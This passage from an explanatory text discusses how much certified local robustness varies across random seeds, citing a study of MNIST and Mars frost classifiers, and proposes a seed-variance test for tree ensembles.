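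### Variation between trained models

Each of these checks applies to one trained model, and training usually involves chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much chance affects certified robustness in neural networks. They trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. All ten were about 99.5% accurate. At ε = 0.007, a verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, but the standard deviation between models was 28.9 percentage points.

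The variation was smaller on images of the surface of Mars, where the models had to detect frost: the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. Le and Cao also split the 100 test images into two halves to see whether the same models did well on both. On MNIST they did, with a correlation above 0.96, but on the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31. Choosing the seed with the best result on one test set may therefore bring little benefit on another.

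Some of the variation may have other causes. Le and Cao stopped training each model when it reached a set accuracy, so the models may have trained for different lengths of time. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so the percentages may partly reflect how easy each model was to verify.

These figures do not apply to tree ensembles. A random forest also depends on the seed, but averaging many trees may reduce the effect. Boosting without random sampling can produce the same model every time. The resilience experiments do not measure this variation because they move the test points and keep the model fixed. Rajhans and Khawarev used five seeds to compare two attacks on tree ensembles, but they measured accuracy under attack, not proven robustness.

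A direct test would train perhaps 20 forests with different seeds and run an exact verifier on the same test points at several values of ε. With small forests, the verifier could decide every point, so differences in verification difficulty would not affect the comparison.
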